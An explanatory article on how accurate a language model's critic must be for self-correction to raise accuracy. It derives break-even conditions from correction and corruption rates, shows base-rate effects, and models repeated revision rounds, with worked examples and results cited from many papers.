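# How accurate must a model's self-critique be before self-correction helps rather than harms?

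## What happens when a model corrects itself?

In self-correction, a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) revises its answer after receiving a critique. The critique can come from the same model, another model, or a program such as a test suite. The critic is whatever judges the answer right or wrong.

When a model revises its answers, it can correct wrong ones but also spoil right ones. Adding a revision step therefore helps only if the critic is accurate enough that the model corrects more answers than it spoils. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, found that even GPT-5 lost accuracy when revising. Once the terms are clear, we can say fairly exactly how accurate the critic has to be.

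The simplest use of self-correction is in answering questions, where the user sees only the later draft. Agents, systems in which a model takes a series of actions such as running code or searching the web, use it over longer tasks. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes several designs. A Reflexion agent writes a critique of each failed attempt and can refer to it during the next. Self-Refine repeats a cycle of writing, criticising and revising. CRITIC adds a check with a tool, such as a code interpreter or a search engine, before it accepts a revision.

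Critique and revision also produce training data. In the best-known early case, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic researchers gave a model requests designed to draw out harmful replies. They had the model criticise its own reply against a written principle, picked at random from sixteen, and then rewrite the reply. They did this four times per request and then trained a model on the rewritten replies. The model revised every reply, whether or not it needed revising. That was reasonable because the first replies were typically harmful, so there were few good replies that revision could make worse. Other methods keep the mistake in the training data. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) describes a family of these methods, in which agents learn from records of attempts that went wrong and then recovered.

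### One problem through the loop

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divide self-correction into an initial response, feedback and refinement. There is also a fourth step, choosing which answer to return, which is easy to overlook because many systems just return the last one.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes complete examples from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. In one, Christina is planning a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. She has invited 16 people, so she needs 0.75 × 16 = 12 bags. At 2 dollars each, they will cost her 24 dollars.

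The model's first answer, 18 dollars, was wrong. It had taken a quarter off the guest list, which left 12 people, and then multiplied by 0.75 again to get 9 bags. The experimenters asked for a critique with the prompt: "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The model reported a mistake and worked out 12 bags. When they asked it to improve its answer based on the problems it had found, it gave 24 dollars, which was correct and counted as its final answer.

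If the critique had found nothing wrong with the 18 dollars, the model would have had no reason to revise, and the wrong answer would have stood. A missed error like this wastes the computation used for the critique, but it leaves the user no worse off than without self-correction.

A false alarm can lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. In another of the examples, Terry eats 2 yogurts a day, a pack of 4 costs 5 dollars, and the question is what Terry spends in 30 days. The model correctly answered 75 dollars (2.50 dollars a day for 30 days). The experimenters then sent the same request to find problems, and the model reported one. It noted that a pack lasts two days and again arrived at 2.50 dollars a day, but then multiplied by 15, the number of packs, instead of 30, the number of days. The revision repeated this mistake and gave a final answer of 37.50 dollars. The wording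 of the request presumably made a false alarm more likely, since it assumes there are problems to find.

Not every false alarm ends this way. In a third example, about counting sheep, the model began its critique by apologizing for a mistake, then redid the sums, got the same correct total of 260, and concluded that there was no problem.

### A hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A critic judges every answer. The model revises only the answers that the critic flags as wrong, and each revised answer replaces the original.

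| First answer | Critic's verdict | Number | Right after the round | Wrong after the round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | passes it | 76 | 76 | 0 |
| Right | flags it (false alarm) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong | passes it (missed error) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong | flags it | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| All | | 100 | 83 | 17 |

Of 100 answers, 77 stay right, 3 go from right to wrong, 6 go from wrong to right, and 14 stay wrong, so accuracy rises from 80% to 83%. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) labels these four outcomes confident, unconfident, critical and stubborn. The same table gives all the basic quantities.

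| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial accuracy, p | share of answers that are right before any revision | 80/100 = 0.80 |
| Sensitivity, s | share of wrong answers that the critic flags | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| False-alarm rate, f | share of right answers that the critic flags | 4/80 = 0.05 |
| Precision, π | share of flagged answers that are in fact wrong | 15/19 ≈ 0.79 |
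| Youden's index, J | s − f | 0.70 |
| Repair rate, R | share of flagged wrong answers that become right when revised | 6/15 = 0.40 |
| Damage rate, D | share of flagged right answers that become wrong when revised | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Correction rate, c | share of all wrong answers that become right in one round | 6/20 = 0.30 |
| Corruption rate, γ | share of all right answers that become wrong in one round | 3/80 = 0.0375 |

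Youden's index, a measure from medical testing, is a critic's sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate. A critic that flags 30% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones has an index of zero, and its verdicts carry no information. Precision, the share of the critic's objections that are correct, also depends on the model's initial accuracy. If the model is right 95% of the time, this critic's precision is only 0.05, so most of its objections are false alarms.

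The repair and damage rates describe the revision, and c and γ describe the whole round. As long as the model leaves unflagged answers alone, c = sR and γ = fD. (Here 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30, and 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375.)

Many real systems break that condition. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) prompts the model to write a new solution in every case, and to "maintain the original logic" if the critique found no errors, so an answer that passed the critique can still change. Other systems have no visible critique. In their basic set-up, Yang and colleagues just ask the question again. We can still measure c and γ in such systems, but we can't compute s and f without verdicts. The nearest substitute is to compare how often the model changes its wrong answers with how often it changes its right ones, as *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) does.

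Revision breaks even when it makes as many corrections as corruptions. If the critic in the example had flagged 8 right answers instead of 4, revision would have spoiled 6 of them at the same damage rate. It would also have repaired 6 wrong answers, so accuracy would have stayed at 80%.

A gate is a rule that decides whether to revise or keep each answer. In the example, the critic's verdict is the gate, as it is in the system that Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which a gate must decide before the revision is generated. Zhang calls a rule that generates the revision first and then picks between the two answers an acceptance policy. Such a rule can't save the computation needed to generate the revision.

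### Other names for the same rates

The terms correction rate and corruption rate come from Reitich's *Correction and Corruption* (2026). Several groups have defined the same pair, or its mirror image, under other names. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) uses "misjudgment rate" for what appears to be the corruption rate, though its definition is loosely worded.

| Work | Wrong answers that become right (c) | Right answers that become wrong (γ) |
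| --- | --- | --- |
| Reitich | correction rate | corruption rate |
| Yang and colleagues | critique score | 1 − confidence level |
| Liu and Meng | error correction rate | error introduction rate |
| Zhang | recovery rate | harm rate |
| *Reflection or Re-Generation?* | recovery rate | 1 − retention rate |
| *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* | correction rate | misjudgment rate |

Yang and colleagues define their two scores as probabilities, because a model that samples its words at random may get the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. Most of the other papers count individual answers instead.

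The false-alarm rate differs from the corruption rate, though the two are easy to confuse. Reitich points out that a critic which only returns a verdict changes no answers, so its mistakes are classification errors rather than corruptions. In the example, the critic raises a false alarm on 5% of right answers, and the round makes 3.75% of all right answers wrong.

The accuracies before and after a round don't determine c and γ either. A rise from 80 to 83 correct answers could equally come from 3 repairs and no damage or from 20 repairs and 17 spoiled answers. Telling these apart requires scoring the same questions before and after the round and keeping the paired results. Even then, as Reitich stresses, the rates are specific to a model, a prompt and a set of tasks, and changing any of these can change them.

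### Where the feedback comes from

Huang and colleagues introduced the term *intrinsic self-correction* for the case where a model reviews its own answer without new information from outside, such as tests, tools, search results or an answer key. A model trained to revise its answers still fits this definition, because it receives nothing new when it answers. Kamoi and colleagues nonetheless put trained correctors in a separate category, so it's worth checking which convention a paper follows.

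Outside feedback gives a model information it didn't have. Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, list sources including other trained models, tools such as code interpreters, knowledge sources such as Wikipedia, and automatic scoring metrics. The quality of this feedback varies widely. A search may return nothing relevant, while unit tests, which are small programs that check how code behaves, can come close to establishing whether the code is correct if they cover all the required behaviour. Outside feedback also complicates comparisons because, as Kamoi and colleagues point out, a model allowed to use a search engine only while revising might have made some of the same gain by searching the first time.

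An oracle is a perfect critic, usually the answer key. It flags every wrong answer and no right ones, so s = 1 and f = 0. In the oracle runs that Huang and colleagues describe, the loop stops as soon as an answer matches the key, so no right answer is revised. For the hundred answers above, an oracle would flag the 20 wrong ones, revision would repair 8 of them at the same repair rate, and accuracy would rise from 80% to 88%. Even if revision repaired none of them, accuracy would stay at 80%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) represents this case by setting the confidence level to 1.

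An oracle run, which uses the answer key to identify wrong answers, is a good measure of how often a model can repair an answer known to be wrong. It does not measure the sensitivity or false-alarm rate of any critic a developer could use in practice. Kamoi and colleagues class such set-ups as unrealistic because anyone who already has the answer key does not need the model's answer. People still cite oracle results as evidence that models can correct themselves, and Huang and colleagues partly blame papers that mention their use of the key only in less prominent sections.

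### Why "critic accuracy" is ambiguous

Two critics can both be 80% accurate, meaning that 80% of their verdicts are right, yet have different effects on the model's answers. On the hundred answers above, 80 of which are right, a critic that never flags anything is 80% accurate and changes nothing. A critic that flags all 20 wrong answers and 20 right ones is also 80% accurate, but at the same repair and damage rates, revision repairs 8 answers and spoils 15, which lowers the model's accuracy from 80% to 73%.

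"Accuracy" can also refer to how well the critic locates a mistake, rather than whether it notices one. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats detecting, locating and correcting an error as distinct abilities, as do Samanta and colleagues. In the gift-bag example, the critique was right that there was a mistake but wrong about where it was. It identified the mistake as the statement that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, but the problem gives that figure, and the real mistake was taking off the quarter twice. The revision was still correct. Bai and colleagues noticed something similar with harmful replies. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewritten replies were generally less harmful than the originals.

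In a single round of self-correction, the sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f describe the model's verdicts, while a better diagnosis can change the result only through the repair rate R and damage rate D. The question about accuracy is therefore which combinations of s and f produce more corrections than corruptions, given the model's initial accuracy, R and D.

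## How accurate must the critic be for one revision to help?

One round of revision raises accuracy if the critic's precision, the share of its objections that are correct, is above D/(R + D), where R is the repair rate and D the damage rate. For the hundred answers above, with R = 0.40 and D = 0.75, the threshold is about 65%. This condition follows from counting the answers gained and lost, and the same count gives two other forms that are easier to use when different quantities are known.

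### Counting gains and losses

Suppose a model answers N questions and gets a share p of them right. It then revises only the answers that the critic flags.

1. The model has (1 − p)N wrong answers. The critic flags a share s of them, or (1 − p)sN.
2. Revision repairs a share R of those, which adds (1 − p)sRN right answers.
3. The model has pN right answers. The critic wrongly flags a share f of them, or pfN.
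4. Revision spoils a share D of those, which removes pfDN right answers.

Subtracting the losses from the gains and dividing by N gives

change in accuracy = (1 − p)sR − pfD

In the example, the gain is 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.06 and the loss is 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.03, so accuracy rises by 3 percentage points, as in the table of outcomes.

The formula is an accounting identity, not a theory of how models behave, so it must reproduce the observed change when all five rates are measured on the same answers. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) prove it in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* for a system that checks a model's chemistry against databases. On molecular formulas, 22% of the models' initial answers were wrong, the checker caught 82% of those errors, and revision repaired 97% of the errors it caught. If we ignore false alarms, the identity predicts that 4.5%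 of the answers will still be wrong after revision, and they observed about 4%.

The break-even condition is easy to derive. Yang and colleagues (2024) wrote accuracy after revision as p(1 − γ) + (1 − p)c, in their own notation, and subtracting p gives the change in accuracy. Several 2026 papers state the condition itself, including *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues), *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde) and a paper by Reitich. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) gives the version with all four rates s, f, R and D. Vasudev and colleagues call the condition "elementary", but point out that people deploy critics without checking it, and that a critic that predicted failures very well still lowered one agent's performance by 26 percentage points.

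### Three forms of the same condition

Revision helps when (1 − p)sR is greater than pfD. Rearranging that inequality gives three equivalent tests.

| Revision helps if | Value in the example | Value needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s/f > (p/(1 − p)) × (D/R) | 15 | 7.5 |
| π > D/(R + D) | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| c/γ > p/(1 − p) | 8 | 4 |

Dividing both sides of the inequality by (1 − p)fR leaves the ratio of the critic's sensitivity to its false-alarm rate on the left and everything else on the right. This is the form to use for comparing critics or deciding how readily a critic should object. Chen and colleagues call the right-hand side λ.

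A critic that does no better than chance has s = f, so its ratio is 1, and acting on its objections helps only if λ is below 1. Revising every answer is the extreme case, with s = f = 1. In the example, λ is 7.5, and revising every answer would repair 8 answers and spoil 60, lowering the model's accuracy from 80% to 28%. If the model had been right only 20% of the time, with the same R and D, λ would be about 0.47 and revising every answer would help. So acting on a critic that beats chance can still lower accuracy, and a weak enough model can gain from revision even if its critic does no better than chance.

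The ratio determines whether revision helps or harms, but not by how much. Under a standard statistical model of confidence scores, any critic better than chance can raise its ratio above λ by objecting rarely enough, but it then flags almost nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore count a gate as beneficial only if it adds at least one percentage point.

**Precision.** Let F be the share of all answers that the critic flags. Of these, πF are wrong and (1 − π)F are right, so

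change in accuracy = F × (πR − (1 − π)D)

This is positive when πR > (1 − π)D, which rearranges to π > D/(R + D). Hegde proves the condition in this form. It involves only flagged answers, so a developer can check it by scoring those answers before and after revision, without knowing how many errors the critic missed.

If revision is simply a fresh attempt, right with probability q whatever the old answer was, then R = q and D = 1 − q, and the break-even precision is 1 − q. Replacing a flagged answer therefore helps if that answer is more likely to be wrong than the new attempt is. The version of Self-Refine that Samanta and colleagues test comes close to this, because the model regenerates its solution from scratch, though it also has the critique. In practice, R will usually be lower than the model's average accuracy, because the wrong answers tend to be on harder questions. Hegde found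 that one weak model repaired so few errors on a retry that break-even precision was 86%.

Since c = sR and γ = fD, the original inequality can also be written as (1 − p)c > pγ, or c/γ > p/(1 − p), where c is the correction rate and γ is the corruption rate. This form doesn't use the critic's verdicts, so it also applies to systems that have no visible critic or that rewrite every answer.

A strong model loses accuracy if revision spoils even a small share of its right answers. Reitich notes that p/(1 − p) is 3 for a model that is right 75% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. Since c can't exceed 1, a model at 95% loses accuracy whenever revision spoils more than 1 in 19 of its right answers, even if it repairs every error. For example, when Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a sample of 200 arithmetic word problems, it got 191 right before revision and 183 after.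 Only nine answers were wrong before revision, so Reitich calculates that revision must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones.

### Two thresholds that look alike

Vasudev and colleagues write their condition as p > d/(r + d), which looks just like the precision condition and isn't. Their p is the failure rate, or 1 − p in the notation above. They study a critic that interrupts an agent partway through a task, and they run the same tasks with and without it. Their r is the share of all failing tasks that the critic rescues, and their d is the share of all succeeding tasks that it derails. Tasks in which the critic never stepped in count towards both. So r and d correspond to c and γ, and the condition reads

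1 − p > γ/(c + γ)

which is the c/γ form again. The threshold falls on the failure rate because c and γ already include how often the critic objects. Hegde's R and D cover flagged answers only, so the critic's behaviour has to come in separately, through its precision.

Mixing up the two thresholds can lead to rejecting a revision step that helps. In the running example, γ/(c + γ) is 0.0375/0.3375, or 11%. The model fails on 20% of questions, which is above that threshold, so revision helps, and accuracy rises by 3 points. Putting R and D into the failure-rate condition by mistake would give a threshold of 65%, and the revision step would be rejected. The two thresholds are equal only when the critic flags right and wrong answers at the same rate, as it does when the model revises everything, in which case precision equals the failure rate.

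### The base-rate effect

The same correction and corruption rates can help a weaker model and harm a stronger one, because the stronger model has more right answers to corrupt and fewer wrong ones to correct. Zhang calls this a base-rate effect. With the rates in the running example (c = 0.30, γ = 0.0375), revision adds 13 points to a model that starts at 50% accuracy and 3 points to one that starts at 80%. Revision breaks even at a starting accuracy of 89%, and at 95% it loses about 2 points.

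Published results on older models clearly show the effect. GSM8K is a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and BoolQ is a set of yes/no questions about short passages.

| Model and task | Source | Initial accuracy | c | γ | c/γ | Needed | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | Yang and colleagues | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 7.5 | 14.6 | −1.5 |
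| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | Yang and colleagues | 71.0% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 5.4 | 2.4 | +7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | Zhang | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Zhang | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 1.8 | 0.2 | +25.5 |

GPT-4 Turbo had a higher ratio of correction rate (the share of wrong answers it fixed) to corruption rate (the share of right answers it spoiled) than Llama3-8B. It still lost accuracy because it started out more accurate and so needed a ratio nearly six times as high as Llama3-8B did to break even. GPT-4 Turbo's two rates would have added 4.7 points to a model starting at 71% accuracy. The two Llama-3.1 models fixed the same share of their wrong answers, but only the one that spoiled three and a half times as large a share of its right answers gained accuracy, because its starting accuracy was lower.

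The effect also seems to show up within a single benchmark. *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science questions, includes a test of self-correction on five models. Revision made 342 answers worse and 233 better, and false alarms accounted for 69.6% of the answers made worse. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones. The models had more right answers to lose on the easy questions, but the repair and damage rates may also vary with difficulty, so the base rate may not fully explain the pattern.

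If a model's first answers are all correct, revision can lower its score but not raise it. When Polat and colleagues asked about physical constants, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 100% at first, then 97% and 94% after correction. Drops that small could be noise.

### A critic that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers

People often want a single figure for how accurate the critic must be. There is one if the critic is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. Call that accuracy a. The critic flags a share a of the wrong answers and mistakenly flags a share 1 − a of the right ones, so s = a and f = 1 − a. Revision then helps when

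(1 − p)aR > p(1 − a)D

Collecting the terms in a gives

a > pD/(pD + (1 − p)R)

The table works this out for a revision step that repairs 30% of flagged errors and spoils 50% of flagged right answers.

| Model's initial accuracy | Critic accuracy needed | Change with an 80% accurate critic (points) | Change with a perfect critic (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 62.5% | +7.0 | +15.0 |
| 70% | 79.5% | +0.2 | +9.0 |
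| 90% | 93.75% | −6.6 | +3.0 |
| 99% | 99.4% | −9.7 | +0.3 |

A critic that is 80% accurate clearly helps a model that starts at 50% accuracy, makes almost no difference to one that starts at 70%, and seriously harms one that starts at 90%. A model that starts at 99% also has more to lose from revision than to gain. Its critic can make only about one mistake in 166 verdicts before revision does harm, and even a perfect critic would add at most 0.3 points.

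In every row the critic has to be more accurate than the model. That is because D is larger than R here, and it isn't a general law. Written in odds, the condition is

a/(1 − a) > (p/(1 − p)) × (D/R)

so the critic's odds of being right must exceed the model's odds multiplied by D/R. If revision repaired 60% of flagged errors and spoiled only 30% of flagged right answers, a critic that was right 54% of the time would be good enough for a model that was right 70% of the time. Repair rates that high are plausible when the critic supplies the correct value along with its objection, as the database checker of Polat and colleagues does.

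### When the critic only has to beat the model

If R and D are equal, the condition becomes very simple, and the critic no longer has to be equally accurate on right and wrong answers. Write A for the critic's overall accuracy. The critic is correct when it flags a wrong answer or passes a right one, so

A = (1 − p)s + p(1 − f) = (1 − p)s − pf + p

and therefore (1 − p)s − pf = A − p. With R = D, the change in accuracy is R × ((1 − p)s − pf), which is

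change in accuracy = R × (A − p)

So revision helps exactly when the critic is right more often than the model.

Yes/no questions are an example, if revising means flipping the answer. Flipping always corrects a wrong answer and always spoils a right one, so R = D = 1 and the change is A − p. The model's accuracy after the round is then p + (A − p) = A, the critic's own accuracy, because keeping the answers the critic accepts and flipping the ones it rejects always produces the critic's answer.

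A critic that never objects has A = p, so it changes nothing, however accurate it looks. The accuracy a critic needs can be high. *LUCID* (2026) tests how well models grade individual steps in mathematical solutions, and 91.6% of the steps in its test set are sound. If a model got the same share of its answers right, even a 90% accurate critic would do harm.

With more than two possible answers, R and D usually differ. Suppose there are K options and the model responds to an objection by picking one of the others at random. It replaces every flagged right answer with a wrong one, so D = 1, and it corrects a flagged wrong answer with probability 1/(K − 1). The break-even precision is then (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for a yes/no question and 75% for a question with four options. On open-ended questions a random replacement is almost never right, so the threshold approaches 100%. Models don't revise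 at random, but the more wrong answers there are, the more the outcome depends on how well the model chooses a replacement.

### Two critics that are both 80% accurate

When R and D differ, the critic with the higher overall accuracy is not always the better one. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, with R = 0.3 and D = 0.6, and we compare two critics for it.

| | Cautious critic | Eager critic |
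| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers flagged | 12 of 30 (40%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Right answers flagged | 2 of 70 (2.9%) | 20 of 70 (28.6%) |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Youden's index | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Precision | 86% | 60% |
| Answers repaired | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| Answers spoiled | 1.2 | 12.0 |
| Change in accuracy (points) | +2.4 | −3.0 |

The eager critic catches 18 more errors than the cautious one but also raises 18 more false alarms, so their overall accuracy is the same. However, each extra catch adds 0.3 correct answers on average, while each extra false alarm removes 0.6. Youden's index is even more misleading than overall accuracy here, because it strongly favours the eager critic, which does harm. Precision is the right measure because revision helps only when precision is above 0.6/0.9, or 67%, and only the cautious critic meets that threshold.

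The earlier algebra shows exactly what overall accuracy leaves out. Without assuming that R = D,

change in accuracy = R × (A − p) − pf × (D − R)

The first term is 3 points for both critics. The second is the share of all answers that are false alarms, multiplied by the gap between D and R. It subtracts 0.6 points for the cautious critic and 6 for the eager one.

Overall accuracy depends both on how well a critic can tell right from wrong and on how readily it objects. When *LUCID* adjusted its grader, overall accuracy rose substantially, mostly because the grader's threshold for approving a step shifted. On a subset with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%.

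A small experiment closely resembles the two-critic example. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems, of which it got 52 right, and then gave the same solutions to different reviewers. When Gemini reviewed its own solutions, it flagged 41 of the 48 wrong ones and 18 of the 52 right ones. A reviewer from another model family, gpt-oss-20b, flagged 27 of the wrong ones and 1 of the right ones. The two reviewers had similar overall accuracy, 75% for Gemini and 78% for gpt-oss-20b, but self-review raised the number of correct answers by 6, while review by gpt-oss-20b raised it by 12.

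With 100 problems, the difference between those two gains could be chance, and so could the gain from self-review. Unlike in the example, R and D changed with the reviewer. Gemini repaired 9 of the 41 errors that it flagged itself and 12 of the 27 that gpt-oss-20b flagged. Self-review did little damage because Gemini gave the same answer again in 15 of the 18 false alarms. In the other three, it changed a correct answer to a wrong one. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, accuracy would have dropped from 52% to 43%.

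Tanveer concludes that precision should matter more than detection rate in choosing a reviewer. That's right for predicting whether revision helps or harms, but a precise reviewer can still be useless. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest reviewer in the experiment, had perfect precision because it flagged only two answers and both were wrong. Gemini failed to correct either of them.

### What the derivation assumes

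The count treats every answer as right or wrong, by the same rule before and after revision. But scoring programs usually mark an answer as wrong if they can't find it in the model's text, so a model that left out its final answer the first time can appear to correct itself just by stating it the second time. Chen and colleagues found that these formatting effects outweighed real changes of answer in 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were common. Changing the prompts could even turn an apparent loss into an apparent gain. Zhang also scores unreadable answers as wrong, and the 17.4% starting accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B above is strikingly low for grade-school arithmetic, so part of its 25.5-point gain may be formatting.

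The same rule applies to answers that earn partial credit, if we count facts instead of answers. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) scores answers about company accounts by the share of required facts that they state correctly. Revision helps when the share of facts that a draft misses, by getting them wrong or leaving them out, exceeds d/(f + d). Here f is the share of missed facts that revision recovers (not the false-alarm rate), and d is the share of correct facts that it damages. In the paper's tests, a generic instruction to check and revise recovered an average of 8.1% of missed facts and damaged 6.7% of correct ones. At those rates, a draft would have to miss more than about 45% of the required facts before this kind of revision helped.

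The formula with s, f, R and D also assumes that unflagged answers stay as they are. If the model rewrites them anyway, even a low error rate can spoil many right answers, because most right answers are unflagged. In the running example, the critic left 76 right answers unflagged. If rewriting spoiled 4% of them, the 3-point gain would disappear, unless rewriting also fixed some of the errors that the critic missed.

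The count weights both kinds of change equally. If spoiling a right answer is k times as bad as repairing a wrong one is good, D becomes kD, which raises the thresholds. The count covers only one round, and a second round starts from a different set of right and wrong answers.

The assumption most likely to fail is that R and D stay constant when something else changes. The formula can describe a completed round without this assumption, but needs it to predict what a better critic would achieve. Hegde warns that a better critic would flag kinds of mistakes that the old one missed, which may be easier or harder to repair. It is also risky to apply rates measured on one mix of questions to another. Reitich tested this on synthetic arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity, with one model seeing another's worked solution before answering again. A single pair of correction and corruption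 rates, estimated on all the levels together, predicted accuracy on an even mix of new problems to within 0.8 points on average. On problems from one level at a time, the average error was 7.1 points, and estimating the rates separately for each level cut it to 3.8. An error of 7 points is larger than most of the gains and losses in this section, so a developer who moves a revision step to harder or easier questions should measure c and γ again.

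## Does repeating the revision help or make things worse?

If the correction rate c and the corruption rate γ stay the same from round to round, repeated revision moves accuracy towards a fixed level, c/(c + γ). Accuracy rises with every round if it starts below that level and falls if it starts above. In practice the rates drift, so a gain in the first round doesn't guarantee gains in later ones.

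### Accuracy over many rounds

Yang and colleagues extended their one-round analysis to many rounds in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. Write aₜ for accuracy after t rounds, so that a₀ is the initial accuracy p. Each round keeps a share 1 − γ of the right answers and repairs a share c of the wrong ones:

aₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)aₜ + c(1 − aₜ) = c + (1 − c − γ)aₜ

This is a two-state Markov model. An answer is either right or wrong, and its chance of changing depends only on its current state.

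Accuracy stops changing at the level L where L = c + (1 − c − γ)L, which gives L = c/(c + γ). Subtracting L from both sides of the recurrence gives

aₜ₊₁ − L = (1 − c − γ)(aₜ − L)

so every round multiplies the distance from L by the same factor, and

aₜ = L + (1 − c − γ)ᵗ(a₀ − L)

The starting accuracy appears only in the last term, which shrinks to zero, so the limit doesn't depend on it. The table shows this for c = 0.3 and γ = 0.05. The limit is then 0.3/0.35, or 85.7%, and each round reduces the distance to it to 65% of its previous value. The last column keeps c = 0.3 but sets γ to zero.

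| Round | Start at 20% | Start at 70% | Start at 95% | Start at 70%, γ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 43.0% | 75.5% | 91.75% | 79.0% |
| 2 | 58.0% | 79.1% | 89.6% | 85.3% |
| 3 | 67.7% | 81.4% | 88.3% | 89.7% |
| 5 | 78.1% | 83.9% | 86.8% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 84.8% | 85.5% | 85.8% | 99.2% |
| Limit | 85.7% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 100% |

The first round changes accuracy by (c + γ)(L − a₀). This is positive only if a₀ is below c/(c + γ), which rearranges to c/γ > p/(1 − p), the break-even condition for one round. As long as c + γ is less than 1, accuracy approaches L without crossing it, so every later round moves accuracy in the same direction as the first. Under constant rates, if the first round lowers accuracy, more rounds can't recover the loss.

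If c + γ is greater than 1, accuracy swings above and below L. In the extreme case, a model reverses its answer to every yes/no question, and its accuracy alternates between p and 1 − p forever. Such high rates are unusual, but when Yang and colleagues prompted Llama3-8B to look for errors in its BoolQ answers, it corrected 62% of the wrong ones and spoiled 45% of the right ones.

### How good a critic the limit requires

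As revision is repeated, the odds of an answer being right approach c/γ, which equals (s/f) × (R/D) if the model leaves unflagged answers alone. With the repair and damage rates from the hundred-answer example (R = 0.40, D = 0.75), a critic whose sensitivity is 15 times its false-alarm rate gives odds of 8 to 1, or 89% accuracy. Holding accuracy at 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, so the critic's sensitivity would have to be about 36 times its false-alarm rate. A critic that caught 75% of errors could then flag only about 2% of right answers.

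Halving both c and γ would not change the limit, but accuracy would approach it more slowly. Individual answers keep changing even after accuracy levels off. At the 85.7% limit in the table, each round still spoils about 4 right answers and corrects about 4 wrong ones out of every 100 answers.

The limits below are extrapolated with the formula from the one-round rates that Yang and colleagues measured on GSM8K.

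| Model | Instruction for revising | Initial accuracy | c | γ | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | question asked again | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | question asked again | 81.3% | 33.8% | 4.4% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | question asked again | 91.9% | 14.5% | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama3-8B | question asked again | 71.0% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 84.4% |
| Llama3-8B | prompt stressing confidence | 71.0% | 32.9% | 6.5% | 83.5% |
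| Llama3-8B | prompt stressing criticism | 71.0% | 47.9% | 22.3% | 68.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo starts 12 points ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the two have almost the same limit, so enough rounds of revision would erase nearly all of its lead. The last three rows show the effect of the prompt. The critical prompt barely raised Llama3-8B's correction rate on these problems and nearly tripled its corruption rate, which turned a gain into a loss. Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they put worked examples of self-correction in the prompt. Examples in which the model kept a right answer lowered both rates. They concluded that prompting alone can hardly improve both rates at once.

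If revision is only a fresh attempt at the question, repeating it doesn't change expected accuracy. Suppose a model gets a question right with probability q on every independent attempt. The chance that its answer goes from right to wrong in a revision is q(1 − q), the same as the chance that it goes from wrong to right, so expected accuracy stays at its initial level however many times the model revises. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* reports something close to this for five older models on 709 four-option maths questions. One revision changed their accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Revising was statistically indistinguishable from answering afresh for four of the models and slightly worse for the fifth.

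### A perfect critic

With an oracle, γ is zero, so the limit is 100% and

aₜ = 1 − (1 − c)ᵗ(1 − a₀)

When Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-8B a simulated oracle, its accuracy followed this formula closely and rose well above its limit without one.

A climb to 100% accuracy isn't strong evidence that a model can correct its mistakes by reasoning. On a four-option question, random guesses will soon hit the right option, and the oracle then stops the loop. The formula also assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of repair. If the model can't solve some of the questions, its accuracy will level off below 100% however many rounds it gets.

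### How well the theory predicts

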